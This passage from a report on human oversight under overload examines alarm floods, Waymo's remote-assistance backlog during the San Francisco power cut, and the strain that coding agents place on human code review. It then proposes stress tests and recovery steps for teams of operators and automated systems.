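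HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* states that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists other causes. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had more time to think, but they would still have had a false valve reading and no overview.

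EEMUA warns that the volume of alarms in adverse conditions can itself cause failures by overloading operators. EEMUA sells the guide meant to prevent this, but the Milford Haven findings support the warning. A disturbance in a chemical plant keeps spreading even when the operator has no time for the next alarm, whereas many AI agents can stop. A company can therefore enforce a limit on agents' requests more strictly than a plant can enforce a limit on alarms.

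### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late and added to the congestion.

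Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The table combines both accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Some traffic lights are dark, but Waymo's vehicles cross the junctions without notable problems |
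| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo vehicle on the way |
| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about that vehicle |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service, and city staff call again to ask when its field team will arrive |
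| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city gets more reports about driverless vehicles than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, but that is the number of stops.

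The late answers also made work for people outside the company. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge in requests from its vehicles.

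These records confirm that requests arrived together, that Waymo answered some of them late, and that the delays added to congestion. It is less certain that this was a full cascade. Congestion caused some of the later stops, but Waymo did not report how many of those stops led to new requests, so we can't tell how much the delays added to the backlog. SFMTA also warns that city records can't fully separate the effects of the stopped vehicles from those of the power cut.

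Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. Suppose each vehicle crosses six dark junctions an hour and asks for confirmation at one in twenty, and each request takes an operator two minutes to answer. A fleet of 100 vehicles then sends 30 requests an hour, which one operator can handle. A fleet of 800 sends 240, which takes eight operators. The company therefore has to recalculate its limits on requests as the fleet grows, even if the software behaves the same.

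It could also have kept vehicles out of the area once too many junctions had dark traffic lights. Some lights were dark about five hours before the vehicles' requests for help surged, so this rule would have taken effect earlier. We know this only in hindsight, and the rule would also have cancelled many trips that went well that afternoon. But there had been an earlier sign of trouble in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

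Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the vehicles. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more information and reduces requests. At the hearing, however, its representative could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

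### Coding agents and their reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before merging.

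Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly output rose to 2.09 times its level in early 2025. AI may not account for all of this. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Reviewers still have to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it.

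| Measure | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
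| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that each person could do only so much careful reviewing, and that the extra demand mostly led to quicker approvals. But the number of comments is an imperfect measure of care, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say.

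Managers who looked only at the number of merged pull requests would have missed the change in reviewing. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. These results don't suggest a sudden drop in quality, but we can learn little from them about security flaws, outages or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

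The study is not evidence of a cascade, because it does not show that hurried reviews created more work. If they had, developers would probably have spent more time fixing recent changes. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8), but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

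The company also kept its backlog from growing without limit by sending less work through human review. This load shedding may have been sensible for simple changes, but He and colleagues found that reviews with written comments never returned to their earlier speed. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human approval, and set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output.

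### Are busy reviewers less careful?

Records from other software projects also suggest that people give less attention to AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports on 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of those without signs of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap.

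The same research discusses "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Others reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, but less than 30 per cent later. In projects active throughout, the later figure was 40 per cent, so part of the decline came from a change in which projects were in the data. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell for every group. This may mean reviewers paid less attention, but it would also happen if they wrote the same number of comments on longer changes.

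Some projects seem to choose which changes to merge without review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some code without review do so for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rate is between 8 and 14 per cent, depending on the type of change. A bug fix can do more immediate harm than a new test, so this pattern fits a deliberate choice better than general neglect.

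The studies disagree about whether AI-written changes are merged faster than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average, although those from four of the five agents received more comments. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, after allowing for author, month and size. The faster merges in the first study may partly reflect simpler tasks or the lack of a review.

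Trust, as well as long lists, may lead reviewers to approve changes quickly. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo argue in *Human control of AI systems* (2024) that people trust a system more the longer it has performed well, and may then accept its output uncritically. A reviewer with only two changes waiting might therefore approve both without reading them closely, and a cap would do little to prevent this.

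All these software records come from ordinary work, where busy periods also differ from quiet ones in the type of change, the deadline and the people involved, so they can't show how much ten more items on a reviewer's list reduce the chance that the reviewer spots a mistake. To measure that, researchers could give reviewers the same changes, some with known errors, and vary only the length of the list or the time between requests.

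### More reviewers, AI screening or slower agents

If agents produce more than people can check, a company can hire reviewers, have another AI system screen the work, or slow the agents down.

| Remedy | Demand on people | Capacity | Errors that several checks could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Rises slightly, because people have to coordinate | Rises, but less than in proportion to staff | Fewer, if reviewers work independently |
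| AI screening | Falls only if people can skip some items | The machine's rises, and each person's stays about the same | More, if the screener and the agent have the same weaknesses |
| Slower agents | Falls | Stays the same, with more time for each item | Little direct change |

Hiring keeps human judgement in the process, but it is expensive and takes time. The company that He and colleagues studied would have needed about twice as many reviewers to keep the load per person at its earlier level. In a sudden surge like the one in San Francisco, extra staff help only if they are already trained and on call.

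AI screening can handle large volumes, but its effect on human work is harder to predict. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot. At any given moment, those written by humans were about 4 per cent more likely to merge than pull requests without a Copilot review, while those written by bots were about 21 per cent less likely. The screening may have exposed poor work by bots, or the bots' work may have been worse to begin with. If the bot-written pull requests stay open longer, they also add to the backlog.

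Suppose agents make serious mistakes in ten of every 100 changes. A screener that catches 80 per cent of every kind of mistake misses two of the ten. If the screener is built on the same model as the agents and can't detect six of the ten, it still catches 80 per cent of the other four, or about three, and misses seven. People who read only the changes it flags won't see those seven.

Adding agents doesn't automatically provide an independent check. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so it does not show how often such teams catch mistakes. The researchers also relied on an AI model to annotate the runs. Still, they concluded that independent judges reading the unused evidence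 could have helped in many of the runs. This supports screening agents' work with a system that does not simply repeat their reasoning.

Slowing the agents is the most direct remedy, but it reduces output. If the software company had let total output grow only as fast as its pool of reviewers, each reviewer's load would have stayed the same, and the company would have produced about half as many pull requests as it did. Managers who have promised to double output are unlikely to accept the reduction unless they also have a target for review.

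For work that can wait, a company should start by capping how much agents send to reviewers, and raise the cap only when reviewers have time to spare. Screening can then put the riskiest items first and return obviously faulty ones to the agents. For requests that can't wait, the company needs trained people on call and fewer machines in places where many could need help at once. Giving the machines better information also helps, as with Waymo's blackout marking, but if that information is wrong, many of them could make the same mistake.

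### What the law requires

KQED reports that from 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, requires companies with driverless vehicles to run a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, the dispatchers' calls to Waymo lasted five minutes on average, mostly on hold. The law forces companies to staff the hotline for surges, but a company could comply and still be slow to answer requests from its own vehicles.

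San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, has asked the state to impose broader duties on robotaxi companies, requiring them to write emergency plans that suit the size of their fleets, test the plans with public agencies and update them as the fleets grow. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of how many aircraft one controller can supervise, saw the power cut as a reason to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

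Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

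Neither article sets a maximum number of systems per person, requests per hour or decisions waiting. Article 14 does require, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. A regulator could argue that a person with 200 approvals waiting can't oversee a system effectively, or lacks the necessary support. Because the Act doesn't set workload limits, a company has to work out its own and be able to justify them.

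## Testing the team and restoring control after overload

A company that sets its own workload limits can find out whether those limits work by testing its people and machines together. The driving software and the operator may each pass a separate test and still fail as a team. Separate tests are easier, though. Engineers can run the software on recordings of streets, and trainers can give an operator a list of requests and count the correct answers.

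Suppose one test shows that one vehicle's software correctly asks for help at one in twenty junctions with dead traffic lights, and another shows that an operator correctly answers 30 requests an hour from a fixed list. Neither test measures how many vehicles will ask for help at once in a power cut. The fixed list also stays the same length however slowly the operator works. To reproduce a cascade, a simulator has to generate new requests when the team leaves earlier ones waiting or answers them badly.

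Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, calls for joint activity testing. This checks how well people and software coordinate when an event disrupts their work, and whether they can resume that work while the effects linger. He cites Rayo and co-workers, who re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents and found that one automated system could hide another's misbehaviour, that links between systems spread failures, and that crews who struggled to reconfigure the automation could face "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". These faults arise between components, so testing components separately is likely to miss them. Because all 18 cases involved trouble, they can't show how often such interactions do harm.

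### A stress test for the whole team

The test below uses the worked example, in which one operator normally receives 0.6 requests a minute. It takes place in a simulator, with the shift's usual staff and the software the company uses.

1. Start at 0.6 requests a minute, then raise the rate to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Hold each rate for 30 minutes so that the backlog has time to settle.
2. Return to 0.6 and wait until the backlog is back to normal. Then add a burst of requests with a single cause, such as a power cut. Use four extra requests in the first run, and eight and 12 in later ones.
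3. Take away one tool without warning, such as the street map or the telephone line to the dispatch office.
4. Raise demand to 0.8 and make the automation fail. In some runs it should stop with an alarm. In others it should keep running but miss things, for example by not reporting a stopped vehicle.
5. Restore the tool and the automation, lower demand to 0.6, and time the recovery. Keep recording for at least an hour.

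If testers began with a burst, a missing map and a software failure all at once, they would see the team collapse but not learn why. They still need to test the combination at the end, because a team that can handle each problem separately may not cope when they occur together. The controller in Zurich, for example, had to manage without a visual warning or direct telephone lines on the night an unexpected aircraft arrived.

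The whole sequence takes about five hours, so tiredness will affect the last stages. Some teams should therefore do those stages first, on another day. Operators who know that a failure is coming will look out for it, so it helps to vary the timing and include sessions in which nothing fails.

### What to record and what counts as a pass

Testers should log the same four facts about each request as in live service. They should also record when the operator noticed each failure and when the operator finished dealing with it. If the operator takes too long to notice failures, the desk needs a better alarm, while slow handling points to a lack of practice or a poor tool. When someone asks for help, testers should record the size of the backlog.

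The pass marks depend mainly on how long each kind of request can safely wait. The marks in the table are proposals, and a company would have to add its own times.

| Stage | Pass | Sign of a hidden problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rising demand | Urgent requests get correct answers in time, and the backlog levels off at each rate | Checks and street closures lapse while answers stay on time |
| Burst | The backlog returns to its earlier level, or help arrives before the tipping point | A supervisor quietly took some of the requests |
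| Missing tool | The team notices, finds another method and tells everyone who relied on the tool | One person does all the extra work |
| Failed automation | Every vehicle, including parked ones, stays safe until the operator takes over | The operator learns of the failure from a passenger |
| Falling demand | The backlog settles where it stood at the same rate earlier, and lapsed jobs resume | The backlog looks normal, but the same vehicles keep asking again |

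The last row compares the team's performance at the same demand before and after the strain. If the team performs worse as demand falls, it is showing either hysteresis or tiredness, and repeating the test after a night's rest can help distinguish them.

A company should require the team to handle bursts of requests as large as the largest in its own records. Testers should then add requests until the team breaks down, because passing the test doesn't show how much more the team could handle. One successful run is also weak evidence. Even after 20 runs without a collapse, the chance of a collapse could still be as high as 14 per cent per run.

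### Why taking over is hard

In the fourth stage the operator has to return to manual, taking over a task after automation has failed or withdrawn. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is hardest for people whose work has been automated. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so someone who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. They then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment, and each correction adds to their workload. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they should be more skilled and less busy than average.

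The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to act within seconds can't do that. A remote operator already starts every request with little background. If the supervisory AI fails, the operator also has to find out which streets are closed, which vehicles are parked and how long each can stay there.

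Automation may also hide a problem by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and thought graceful degradation was the wrong aim for a computer. Gradual decline, though generally preferred, gives people more time only if they can see it happening.

On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the automation handed control to the crew shortly after it detected faulty airspeed readings, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. The accident report listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, has since recommended that pilots regularly practise flying by hand. This supports the argument about skill, although a single crash with several causes can't show how much skill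 the crew had lost.

Practice in a simulator has a limit too, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of set responses. Similarly, a team that meets the same failure every time it takes the stress test may memorize the response and pass without getting better at handling surprises.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

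Bainbridge did not estimate how much performance suffers. Onnasch and co-workers tried to measure this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when software does more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe the result with the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

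The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 after the automation failed, across nine. With more automation, people also tended to know less about the state of the system (−0.29) and reported slightly less workload, although the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

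The loss was much more consistent, at −0.90, in experiments where the software went from analysing information to choosing the action. That figure comes from only six experiments, and some of them may not have tested a failure. It suggests that a fleet operator who still chooses between two proposed routes will take over better than one whose software picks the route. However, all of these correlations measure how consistently performance got worse, not by how many seconds or errors. Also, most of the participants were students.

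Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the claim with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system with several degrees of automation. More automation did not significantly worsen their handling of faults, and their situation awareness improved on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

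Wickens and colleagues dispute that conclusion. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working, so the crews never had to do without their automation. The awareness test covered which readings mattered most, but not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and remained sceptical.

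The objection about the valve matters most for a designer. A working aid may well help people handle a fault elsewhere, and the nuclear study is some evidence that it does. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, similarly found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. Neither result shows what happens when the aid itself fails. The stress test has to include both situations, because a power cut can stop a fleet desk's vehicles while the supervisory AI works normally, and the AI can fail when nothing else is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from real work is thin, and regard the question as open.

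### What predicts a good takeover

Workload just before a failure may matter as much as the amount of automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. Half had software that only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. The other half had software that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The three half-hour scenarios contained 30 conflicts in total, and the software missed the same six in both groups.

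Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. The standardised difference in time was 0.46, or a little under half the typical spread between people. A 12-second delay hardly matters for a parked vehicle but could be serious in moving traffic. These students saw a failure about every 15 minutes, and operators who rarely see one may well take longer to notice it.

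The simulation paused every three minutes so the students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues averaged each student's last two ratings before each failure and compared the average with that student's usual level. The last column illustrates the effects for a hypothetical student who normally resolves 80 per cent of the missed conflicts.

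| One point above the student's own average | Change in the odds of resolving the conflict | Instead of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust in the automation | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |

This supports testing the team by making the automation fail at high load, because a test on a quiet shift would probably overstate how well the team performs. It also means a supervisor could get some warning several minutes before a failure. To explain the benefit of trust, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students who trusted the software more may have learned to predict it better, including when it would miss something.

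These predictors are not yet reliable enough to control automation. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that rising trust slowed takeovers and that workload had no effect, but neither result appeared again. The participants were students, and the software failed completely each time instead of handing over in stages. It is also unclear how a system should respond to the warning. Giving a busy operator more automation might lower their workload, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. It could also slow the next takeover. Postponing less urgent work avoids that conflict.

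### Why normal demand may not restore control

After a collapse, a team can keep getting worse even when demand returns to normal. In the worked example, an operator with 20 requests waiting completes only about 0.2 a minute, while 0.6 a minute normally arrive. The backlog will shrink only if arrivals drop below 0.2 a minute, a third of the normal rate, or if the team removes at least nine requests at once. Removing nine would leave 11, just under the tipping point of 11.9.

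| Action with 20 requests waiting | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Let arrivals return to 0.6 a minute | The backlog grows by 0.4 a minute |
| Cut arrivals to 0.3 | It still grows, by 0.1 a minute |
| Stop all arrivals | It falls to 11 after about 26 minutes |
| Remove eight requests, with arrivals at 0.6 | The remaining 12 slowly increase |
| Remove nine | The remaining 11 fall to 2 after about 40 minutes |
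| Remove twelve | The remaining 8 fall to 2 after about 19 minutes |

Removing nine requests is the bare minimum. With 11 waiting, the backlog shrinks by only one request every 16 minutes, and a single unexpected request would push it past the tipping point again. Removing another three requests halves the recovery time. Stopping all arrivals works slowly because the operator is still overloaded and takes 26 minutes to clear nine requests, compared with nine minutes at their best.

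All of this depends on how much an overloaded operator slows down. If the operator slows to a minimum of 0.7 requests a minute, returning to normal demand would restore control, but the backlog would take about two hours to fall back to 2 requests. The final stage of the stress test can show whether returning to normal demand would be enough for a particular team.

### Recovery in order

The following order comes from the arithmetic and from the reasons given below it. No experiment described here has compared it with another.

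1. Stop new work. Cancel trips that have not started, and send no more vehicles into the affected area.
2. Put machines in safe states. Park every vehicle that can wait without blocking anyone, and note how long it can stay.
3. Sort the backlog. Delete requests that no longer need an answer, group those with one cause, and put the rest in order of deadline.
4. Add people who already know the situation. Give each of them a separate part of the work.
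5. Return tasks in stages. Release the parked vehicles a few at a time, and give back checks and street closures last.

Stopping new work comes first because, in the model, every minute at normal demand adds requests that the team must later remove. Stopping new work is seldom enough by itself, since vehicles already mid-trip can still send requests. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo suspended its service at 17:55, and the city's reports about driverless vehicles peaked over the next two hours. Those reports covered every company and may have lagged behind events, but they are consistent with a slow recovery.

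Bainbridge argued that shutdown to a safe state should be automatic if it is simple and cheap. If the process can be left for several minutes, a person has time to diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and Bainbridge argued that nobody should build a system without such a response if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures that develop at speeds in between, operators can gain time with a few responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking. Shutdown should be automatic for a legally parked taxi, but a truck on the freeway may need a practised response.

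A colleague or the supervisory AI should sort the backlog instead of the overloaded operator, for whom Moray and co-workers' finding that planning uses up the time it would save matters most. Some of the requests may no longer be relevant. In San Francisco, almost all the long stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, so a quick check for vehicles that are moving again could shorten the list.

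A parked vehicle counts as removed only if the operator no longer has to think about it. A vehicle with a deadline five minutes away still puts pressure on the operator. Someone else therefore has to keep the list of parked vehicles until the operator recovers.

### When newcomers add load

Extra people help only after they know enough to act. The shuttle controllers could use extra specialists quickly because on-call staff had studied the mission beforehand, whereas the support worker near the Zurich controller's desk had no clear role and could do little. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes for plant operators starting an ordinary shift gives a rough idea of how long someone may need without such preparation, though a crisis may take longer to understand.

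A briefing also takes up the overloaded operator's time. Suppose an operator with ten requests waiting, who would have recovered alone, stops for five minutes to brief a colleague. At 0.6 arrivals a minute, the backlog grows to 13, which is past the tipping point. The newcomer then has to take at least two requests immediately so that the operator can recover. If the operator starts the same briefing with 20 requests waiting, the newcomer and the others have to remove 12, compared with nine without the briefing.

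It is therefore better for the newcomer to get the background from someone else or from the log, and to take a block of work that needs little explanation, such as every new request from another district. Enstrom and Rouse, whom Bainbridge cites, compared people who don't know what a computer is handling to a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

The evidence for returning tasks in stages is indirect. Ephrath and Young remarked that people need time to change from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves, and the aviation re-analysis describes the trouble that large, late transfers cause. Overloaded operators may also take tasks back too early. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer do most of the assigning under light loads but overrode it much more often under heavy ones.

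Suppose nine vehicles are parked and the operator's backlog has fallen back to 2. In the model, releasing one vehicle every five minutes raises arrivals from 0.6 to 0.8 a minute and cuts the margin from 10.4 to 6.8, and the last vehicle leaves after 45 minutes. Releasing one every ten minutes takes 90 minutes but keeps a margin of 8.6. The slower pace is safer if the vehicles can stay parked and the cause of the first surge might return.

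### Keeping capacity in reserve

Recovery is so slow that acting before the tipping point is far cheaper. Woods calls the ability to do this capacity for manoeuvre, meaning that people and machines start to adapt while they still have room to, instead of waiting until they have none. It is one of five proposals for teams of people and software agents. He cites early work on four of them:

| Proposal | How far people have tried it |
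|---|---|
| Study how automation helped or hindered in past incidents | The re-analysis of 18 aviation cases |
| Help people change the set-up of their automation as events change | Woods reports no trial, only high demands on people and minimal support |
| Draw "What's Next" diagrams of what each software agent will do | Custom examples, but no tools for large systems |
| Keep capacity for manoeuvre | Demonstrations in flight-deck automation and in networks of digital services |
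| Test and model joint activity | Computer models of work, design guidelines and a study of people using AI advice |

In that last study, AI help was useful or harmful depending on how hard the problem was, and explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result. This is a good reason to test easy and hard cases separately. Woods presents his proposals in a set of slides that give no effect sizes and do not compare organisations that adopted the proposals with others that did not. For now the proposals are sensible directions, and early demonstrations support some of them.

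A fleet desk can apply the idea of spare capacity without waiting for new tools. When the operator calls for help, the remaining margin has to cover the growth in the backlog until that help becomes useful:

Margin needed = growth in backlog per minute × minutes until help is useful

If the backlog is growing by 0.3 requests a minute and a second operator needs ten minutes to get ready, the desk needs a margin of more than 3 requests when it calls for help. If the second operator also needs 15 minutes to understand the situation, the margin must be more than 7.5. At 0.8 arrivals a minute, the whole margin in the worked example is 6.8, so a colleague who knows nothing about the situation would be ready too late if called only once the first operator feels busy.
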